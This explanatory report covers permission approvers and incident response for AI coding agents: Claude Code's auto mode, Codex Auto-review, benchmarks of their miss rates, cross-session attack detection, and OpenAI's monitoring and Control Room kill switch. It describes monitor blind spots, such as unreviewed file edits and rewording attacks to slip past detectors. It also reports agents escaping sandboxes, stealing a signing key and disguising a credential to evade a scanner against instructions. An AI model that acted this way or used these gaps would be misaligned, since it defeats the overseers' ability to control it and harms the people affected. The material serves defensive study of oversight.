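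Users know things that an agent's records don't contain, such as which jobs on a shared cluster belong to a colleague, or what they meant by "clean up". A hidden instruction that redirects the agent also can't directly control the person reading the approval prompt. In tests of Progent, careful human review reduced the attack success rate to zero.

Human approval only works if the person reads what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier put the figure at 93%. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands that an attentive user would approve too, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users are much more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

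### Approval fatigue

To test whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's model-based approver.

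| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode.

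The testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved most dangerous commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who describe OpenAI's own approver in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give lack of expertise as another reason users approve commands they don't fully understand.

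The study has several limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and knew less about what a command might damage. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who click faster. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in the study. The result is good evidence that people who see a stream of prompts miss obvious dangers, but it provides little evidence about a careful engineer who reviews two commands a day on a system she knows.

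Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. This comparison is more realistic than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

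### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes the order of checks for a command like the one Claude proposed in the billing case.

Claude Code first checks each command against the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as those for every shell command or any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

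Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions, along with edits to files in the project folder other than some protected files. Anthropic exempts these edits from the classifier because waiting for it would slow routine coding and developers can review the edits later through version control.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and the creation of sub-agents. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows go ahead, and any it flags go to the second stage, which reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

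In the billing case, the default rules block granting cloud permissions, so the first stage should flag the action. The second stage would then check whether the user had authorised this particular grant, and a request for read-only billing access doesn't cover an administrator's role. Claude receives the reason for the block and can try a narrower role or ask the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

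Anthropic tells the classifier to judge what a command would do, not just how it looks. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must assess the script's contents. It must also treat anything Claude chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't give Claude permission to change anything. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked in auto mode even if the user asks for them.

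### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Recent versions also include the project's standing instructions and leave out simple lookups. Claude Code removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, because hidden instructions usually arrive through them. If a web page tells Claude to upload a file of passwords, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it can still detect that the user never asked for the upload.

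Because the classifier doesn't see Claude's messages or the tool results, it has less information about where a value came from. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found the name in a list or invented it. But when Anthropic added Claude's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

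A separate program scans tool results for hidden instructions before Claude reads them and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. A successful injection must therefore get past this scan, redirect Claude, and lead to a tool call that the classifier accepts.

Sub-agents get extra checks because they treat the main agent's instructions as the user's. The classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while it is still clear that the main agent chose the task. It then reviews the sub-agent's actions as it does the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, because something the sub-agent read may have redirected it. This last check only adds a warning, so the main agent still receives the report, and the check doesn't undo any harm the sub-agent has already done.

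### Error rates and consent

Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier in March 2026:

| | False blocks, real tool calls (n = 10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (n = 52) | Misses, synthetic data leaks (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can release them but can't catch any the first stage missed. As a result, it reduces false blocks about 20-fold but also lets through some actions that should have been blocked.

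The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, because all 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. One user said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed code changes. Claude then force-pushed, which overwrote the shared history of the code, though the request didn't cover that. In other sessions, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic says it tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks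 of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

According to the current documentation, users who consent to a risky action must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch. An approval normally covers one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it, but the classifier has to find it in the transcript each time, so the prohibition can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

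*Ajar* (2026), a study of the excess access that agent defences leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's message contained the instruction for it. This is partly intentional, because users are entitled to authorise risky actions. However, auto mode may do little to protect a user who asks for the wrong thing or pastes in instructions without reading them.

A human approver has the clearest advantage on questions of consent. The user in the pull-request case knew whether they wanted the history overwritten, so one question beforehand would have settled it.

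### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they might affect and whether they concerned a high-impact system.

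Each request had a fixed list of items the agent was allowed to act on. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" allowed it to cancel one job, but not similarly named jobs for other tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers with simulated tools. It attempted 253 state-changing actions, and Ji and colleagues compared auto mode's decision on each one with the list for that request.

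| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed | Safe | Safe but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier (93) | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All (253) | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The overall miss rate was 81% because the classifier approved most of the unsafe actions it reviewed, and more than a third of all actions never reached it. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, Claude edited the file that listed the jobs, and auto mode permits edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier. Claude edited the file because that was the most readily available method that worked, not to evade the check.

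The simulation probably exaggerates the second failure. On a real cluster, the list of running jobs is usually kept on a server, so editing a local file wouldn't cancel anything. But many projects contain files that control live systems, such as deployment settings, and being "reviewable via version control" offers little protection if a change takes effect before anyone reviews it.

The classifier was stricter when more was at stake, but still not very accurate. It missed 88.1% of unsafe actions on low-impact systems and 74.7% on high-impact ones, while its rate of false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Claude safely completed 32.8% of requests with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed without it. Nearly all the benefit came from service restarts.

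Another Claude model used the fixed lists to judge whether each action was unsafe. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues say the disagreements don't affect their main findings. More importantly, nobody gave these actions to human approvers. A user who had asked about ticket 4812 might well have noticed a command naming ticket 4819, or might have clicked through it like the testers in Anthropic's study.

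Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and its rules. The current defaults block changes to a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named, which covers some of these cases directly. Ordinary edits inside the project folder are still exempt.

### Why the published miss rates differ

A fourth miss rate comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Of these, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the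 attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

| Miss rate | What counted as dangerous | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Apollo's synthetic attacks | Some of the attacks had helped Anthropic strengthen the classifier |
| 11% | Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | Obvious cases, with no dispute about consent |
| 17% | 52 real overeager actions by Claude | Small sample that includes only actions somebody noticed |
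| 81% | 142 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | Includes 51 edits that the classifier never received |

These rates come from different versions of the classifier and different kinds of danger, so they don't contradict each other. They also can't be used to predict how many dangerous actions would get through in an ordinary week. The two most comparable rates are Anthropic's 17% and the 70.3% that Ji and colleagues measured on actions the classifier reviewed. Both concern an agent that went too far while trying to help, but Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they say their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

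The classifier tends to do well when a command is dangerous in almost any context and badly when the danger depends on exactly what the user meant.

### Commands that hide their effects

Neither a person nor a model can judge the risk of a command if they can't see what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command that runs instructions stored in a project file. The approver sees the same command in a project where those instructions delete only the build files and in one where they also delete the source code and its history.

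Anthropic's classifier can judge a script that Claude wrote during the session, because the tool calls contain it. It doesn't receive the contents of a script that was already in the project, because Claude Code removes the results of file reads from the classifier's input.

Wu and colleagues built an approver called Caper that runs each command in a container with no network access before approving or rejecting it. Caper records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

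Caper was tested inside Claude Code against the built-in classifier (auto mode), with the same agent and the same approving model for both. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks with a hidden risk, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 10.0% under Caper. On 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, the rates were 62.7% under auto mode and 6.9% under Caper.

Each of those 102 tasks also had a version in which the tool was harmless. In the researchers' own harness, Caper blocked 1.0% of these harmless versions. The same model without the record of effects blocked 61.8%, because it treated commands it could not check as suspicious. Stricter judgement alone would therefore not solve the problem.

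Auto mode ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier in these tests, so its scores don't describe the product Anthropic ships. Wu and colleagues also built the second benchmark around the kind of harm that Caper is designed to reveal. Caper can undo changes inside its container, but it can't recall an email or restore a remote database, so it has to cut network access during the trial run. Assigning a cloud role is a remote action, so Caper could have recorded only an attempted connection in the billing case.

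### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, runs inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions the sandbox doesn't permit, such as reaching the network or editing a file outside its folder. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent approves or denies these requests in place of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and requested permission for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three.

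OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, shows that this reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It reads the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and the calls and results of relevant tools, but not Codex's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could check whether a job's name came from a real list. The extra information also exposes it to hidden instructions in tool results and to Codex's own account of what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws, misled it into approving some commands.

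On synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The injection figure rose to 9.8% when the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered many of those misses too minor to block. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions that users would approve, but it is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, because users approve things so readily.

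Auto-review only examines requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent could, without review, destroy the files it is supposed to be working on. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks would never reach its reviewer. Claude Code has a similar gap for file edits, but it sends most shell commands to the classifier even when they affect only the project.

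Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products directly. The company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each, on the versions available on 17 July 2026.

| Product and model | Attacks that succeeded without an approver | Attacks that succeeded with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
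| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attacks succeeded with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. These results are better evidence about the models than about their approvers, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, leaving it almost nothing to stop. Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

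There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. The scenarios covered only prompt injection, so they don't show which approver is better at stopping an overeager agent.

### Current defaults and when to involve a person

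Auto mode began as a research preview for Claude Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) confirmed this in November and lists the main exceptions. Scripted runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt, start in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval. Organisations using Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law also start in manual mode. When Auto-review launched in Codex in April, the default was still to ask the user.

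Neither company presents its approver as a guarantee. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode, and that Anthropic replied that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and network controls. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Soldani suggests manual mode for sensitive code, unfamiliar tasks and people still learning the tool.

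A team can divide approvals between people and a model. In auto mode, an ask rule can require a person's approval for a few commands, such as those that publish code, while the classifier handles the rest. People are more likely to read each prompt when there are fewer, although no study here has measured how well they review prompts at a rate such as three a day. Reviewing the plan before work starts is another good use of a person's time, since users reject plans far more often than single commands.

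Soldani also lists questions to ask before approving a command. Which files, accounts or machines will it affect? Does it name its target exactly, or use a pattern that could match more? Can anyone reverse it? In the billing case, the first question would have been enough if the prompt showed the role and the person knew what it allowed.

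## What should happen automatically when a threat is detected?

After blocking an agent's action, a company still has to decide what to do about the agent. The agent may try another route, it may already have done harm that no check caught, or hundreds of similar agents may be doing the same thing. People are often too slow to respond by hand, as OpenAI's responders were on 19 July, so companies can choose some responses in advance and let software carry them out.

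### What sets off a response

The simplest trigger is a single forbidden call, such as Claude's attempt to assign an administrator role in the billing case. A fixed rule or a permission classifier can detect the call before it runs, so refusing it is often enough.

Other threats appear only across a sequence of calls that are each acceptable on their own. A trajectory monitor looks for these threats by evaluating an agent's whole sequence of actions. By the time the sequence looks suspicious, some of the actions have already run, so the response may also have to repair their effects.

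An attacker can also spread the steps over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lists files in one session, reads a configuration file in the next, summarises the credentials in a third and sends a "report" to an outside address in a fourth. A detector that keeps no record of earlier sessions can't connect these steps.

Azarafrooz, of Intrinsec AI, published a benchmark of such cases in April 2026. It contains 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resemble attacks. Three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to distinguish the attacks from the harmless scenarios. One judged each session alone, and another read every message from every session at once. The third read only a running selection of up to 50 messages, ranked by apparent importance.

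Azarafrooz then had a second model reword each session that looked suspicious on its own. The model kept details such as file paths and web addresses, and reworded the session again if the single-session detector still flagged it.

| What the detector read | Attacks detected, original | Attacks detected, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
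| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The drop in the first row is unsurprising, because the rewording targeted that detector. The detector in the second row missed half of the reworded attacks even though it had all the evidence and the messages fitted easily into the model's input. Giving a model more history therefore doesn't guarantee that it will find the pattern.

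Even the best detector raised false alarms in 3 of the 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks, so its alarms are a poor basis for terminating agents automatically. The detector that reads everything can't interrupt an attack because it runs only after all the messages have arrived. The selection's score doesn't strictly show that the alarm came before the harmful step. Azarafrooz tested only one family of models and presents the results as evidence about general patterns, not as a ranking.

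OpenAI monitors its own agents in stages, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.

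In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring now covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of Codex. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox.

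### Seven responses, from mild to severe

An alert can lead to anything from one refused call to the suspension of every similar agent. The table sets out the main steps.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call and let the agent continue | One action | The agent, with all its rights | Approve the call and let the agent try again |
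| Pause and ask | The agent's next actions | Programs it has already started | Approve the work and resume the session |
| Reduce rights | Some kinds of action, such as writing | Work that needs only the remaining rights | Grant the missing rights again |
| Revoke credentials | New requests that use those credentials, once services reject them | The agent, and access through any other credential | Issue new credentials |
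| Isolate | Contact with networks and other agents | The agent and its programs inside the sandbox | Reopen connections one at a time |
| Terminate | The agent's own process | Separate jobs and any changes made elsewhere | Start a new session from saved work |
| Suspend all similar agents | Every agent with the same model, task or weakness | Whatever those agents left behind | Review and restart each group of tasks |

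The best automatic response depends on the cause. If Maya's invoice agent tries to edit an invoice when it only needs to read invoices, removing its editing rights stops the problem and lets the search continue. If someone has stolen the agent's token, the company has to revoke it, because the thief could still use it while the agent is paused. Suspending all similar agents makes sense when they share a weakness, as the agents in OpenAI's July tests did.

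When refusals don't stop an agent, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user. It does this after three consecutive denials or 20 in one session. The consecutive limit detects an agent that keeps trying to get past one obstacle, and the session limit also detects one that makes harmless calls between blocked attempts.

At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic published in March, an agent would get 20 mistaken denials in about 5,000 harmless reviewed actions. Three in a row could happen much sooner, because an agent that repeats a harmless command may get the same wrong verdict each time. Since the denials may be mistaken, asking the user is a suitable response, and one answer can put the agent back to work.

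### What makes a clean stop difficult

Revoking a token doesn't always end access immediately. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. If an administrator withdraws Maya's ten-minute token after one minute, the invoice service may keep accepting it for the other nine. Some tokens last much longer. The anonymous tokens that agents at OpenAI obtained in July for Artifactory, the package store, were valid for a year.

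Continuous access evaluation can shorten this delay. The service that accepts the token, here the invoice service, subscribes to notices from the system that manages identities. If someone disables Maya's account or detects a threat, that system sends a notice, and the invoice service rejects her token at the next request even though it hasn't expired. The agent's harness then has to ask for a new token, and the authorisation server can refuse.

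This works only with services that support it, takes effect only when the notices arrive, and can't reverse a request that a service has already accepted. For other services, very short token lifetimes are the simplest substitute, though the harness then has to renew tokens more often.

A stolen signing key is a bigger problem because its holder can create new tokens that look genuine. Agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July, and the material they left behind let other agents create administrator credentials six days later. OpenAI would have had to replace the key to prevent that, because revoking individual tokens wouldn't have stopped agents from creating new ones.

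Sub-agents and scheduled jobs can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. If Maya's agent schedules a nightly invoice search and the company then shuts the agent down, the scheduler may still run the search with its own credential. A company can prevent this by recording which agent started each job and giving the job that agent's session number. Software can then stop everything with that number, including jobs on other machines.

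Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a supplier to a new payment system, and the company terminates the agent after it deletes the old record but before it creates the new one. Nobody can now pay the supplier. A database can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but that protection rarely extends across two companies' services. Developers therefore need to define safe stopping points and a way to reverse each step. If an attacker may control the agent, a separate program should carry out the reversal.

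Terminating a container can also destroy evidence, because its memory and temporary files may be lost. If the agent isn't doing immediate harm, responders can cut its network access and copy its memory and files before terminating it. Waiting carries a risk too. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July records a clean-up of containers and storage that agents had created, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the tests.

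### AIR, from detection to a new rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system called Agent Incident Response that handles detection, repair and prevention without waiting for a person. The paper presented it in February 2026 as the first incident-response framework for language-model agents.

In their example, a user asks a coding agent to organise a project folder and write a report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected working folder. This may help with the report, but it exposes the file. A simplified version of the AIR rule for such cases is:

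```
trigger     the agent has used its Python tool
check       a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder
remediate   delete the copy and look for other exposed files
```

AIR checks its rules after every completed step, using a trigger to select only those that concern the tool just used. The agent then inspects its environment and recent actions to decide whether a rule applies. If one does, the agent deletes the exposed copy to contain the incident, then looks for other exposed files to complete the recovery. AIR then ends the original task.

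Finally, AIR has the agent write a preventive rule based on the incident. In this example, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. AIR applies the rule before the agent acts, which should stop a later agent from making the copy.

The researchers tested AIR on coding tasks, simulated household tasks and web browser tasks, using GPT-5 as the model throughout. The figures below add up the results for each group and count only tasks in which the agent did something unsafe.

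| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Prevented from recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 that AIR could repair | 535 |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

For the coding agent, repair applied to only seven of the 25 types of incident. The other 18 included deleting sensitive files or posting them online. AIR could detect these incidents and write rules against them, but it couldn't restore the deleted files or recall the posts.

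AIR's speed also limits how much harm it can prevent. The coding agent took an average of 7 seconds to recognise an incident and 11 seconds to respond. In the billing case, an unwanted administrator role would have existed for about 18 seconds, long enough for a program to use it. Writing the preventive rule took another 49 seconds. The other two agents took longer to respond, at 22 and 26 seconds.

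Written repair instructions clearly helped. When Xiao and colleagues removed them and let the agent work out its own repair, success fell from 92.3% to 81.0% on household tasks and from 97.7% to 76.6% in the browser, and repairs took about 30% longer. Agents seem to be mediocre at working out how to fix problems they have just caused.

The preventive rules also worked well in a repeated test. In 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third, with only nine rules. Household incidents fell from 67 to five and then two. But each round used the same tasks, so the results are stronger evidence that the rules prevent recurring incidents than that they prevent new ones.

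AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. With only 50 household tasks, the true false-alarm rate there could still be as high as about 6%. The browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for unrelated reasons, so many of those runs may have ended before any step that could cause a false alarm. The researchers report no such test for the coding agent. The checks made safe household and browser tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

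People wrote the rules for the main tests. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, but some rules were too narrow or too vague, and some specified impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

AIR's biggest weakness is that the same model that caused the incident also decides whether anything went wrong and repairs the damage with its own tools. This is reasonable for an accidental error, but a hidden instruction that has taken control of the agent might also cause it to conclude that nothing is wrong. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person or a separate checker. For cases that may involve an attack, a separate checker seems necessary from the start.

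### Challenges and containments in Beyond Zero

AIR always ends the task after an incident. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, May 2026), which presents Google's plan for controlling access by people and agents, proposes a more gradual approach for company data.

Their system checks each action on each resource against fixed rules and a model's assessment of the situation. If the assessment is unclear or the risk is high, the system issues a challenge. The person might have to give an explanation, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. They keep their access if they pass. A containment lasts longer than a challenge and withdraws some or all of the person's access. Passing a further challenge lifts some containments, but only the security team can lift others, possibly after interviewing the person and their manager.

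The paper's main example is SalesGenie, an invented agent with permission to read sales reports. It tries to read a highly confidential strategy document. Google's older system checks the identities and machines of the agent and its user, finds them valid and allows access.

The new system also takes the user's job into account. This user handles financial-services accounts in the American Northeast and has recently tried to access other data unrelated to that job. The strategy document is normally relevant only to the strategy and finance teams, and company policy requires users to have a matching work assignment to access data this sensitive. The system therefore issues two challenges: the user must confirm that they meant SalesGenie to open the document, and the team that owns the document must approve.

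Meanwhile, a slower investigation examines the user's recent activity. In the example, the user fails the challenges, and the investigation might find signs that they were trying to take data out of the company. The system then contains the user. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make nearly all such decisions and people to review a tiny percentage.

Containing the user makes sense if an employee is stealing data through an agent or a thief has taken over an employee's account, but less sense if a hidden instruction in a sales report led SalesGenie to open the document. A user who answers "no, I didn't ask for that" has helped identify a hijacked agent, so the system should contain SalesGenie and leave the user's other work alone.

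The challenge also has to reach a person by a route the agent doesn't control. An agent could easily write a convincing explanation for its own request, or treat an automated reply as permission, as Astra sometimes did in AISI's September test. A physical security key is harder for an agent to misuse, but a touch proves only that someone was present, not that they read the request.

Valente and Zalewski don't report any test results, so their paper doesn't show how often employees would face challenges or lose access by mistake.

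### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has tried a version of this graduated approach on one of its own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, it often kept looking for a way around them, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

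In one case, OpenAI asked the model to speed up the training of a small language model and told it to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the challenge's public instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it because its code contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It explained this in its comments to the user.

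OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, which the model had been doing poorly. OpenAI also added a trajectory monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The user can inspect what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI doesn't give percentages. The replays were imperfect copies, so the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action again.

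Some of the misses sound more serious than the label suggests. In one, the model connected to other machines without good reason and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command happened to time out. Neither caused harm, but a slightly different setup could have led to lost work or unauthorised access.

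OpenAI restored limited access and later reported several weeks without a serious circumvention of the safeguards. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Its monitoring at the time focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs and didn't cover every research task that used tools, and a trajectory monitor can pause only the sessions connected to it.

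### The 30-minute rule and automated shutdown

After the July incident, OpenAI changed how responders handle alerts they are unsure about. On 18 August it announced that a likely breach of a critical security boundary would page its safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the staff on call had let the ExploitGym run continue.

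On 2 September, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) says that the goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, but that people still made the decision to shut down at the time.

An incident on 20 September showed why the shutdown mechanism mattered as much as the deadline. A research model in training used a gap in network filtering to reach the internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a responder started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Under the 30-minute rule, a pause should have followed within about 50 minutes of the escape. But *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI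 pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

OpenAI has since introduced a central system for stopping its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job first registers and receives an identifier. Whenever the job requests output, the software running the model checks whether that identifier is still authorised. Once someone stops the job, every later request fails, whichever of the company's models it uses.

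The 35-second delay comes from caching. Checking every request with the central service would create a heavy load, so the software reuses recent approvals for a short time, much as a service accepts a token until it expires. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Model requests also stop if Control Room itself breaks down or an attacker disables it, according to a Russian news report, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This already applied to frontier research when the report appeared, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system.

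A monitoring model can send Control Room a command to stop a job, so OpenAI now has the parts needed to shut jobs down without a human decision. It's unclear how often this happens. CIOL notes that the company hasn't published the number of jobs stopped, the number of false alarms that led to a stop, or any independent test of the system.

The 35 seconds also begin only when someone or something orders the stop. In the September incident, detection took up to 15 minutes, and the rule allows another 30 minutes for a decision. Faster decisions would save far more time than removing the remaining 35 seconds.

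### When stopping the model isn't enough

Control Room cuts off a model's output, but the research program that requested the output may continue to run. A script that an agent has already written and started can also keep running without the model, and a thief can still use a credential that an agent has published.

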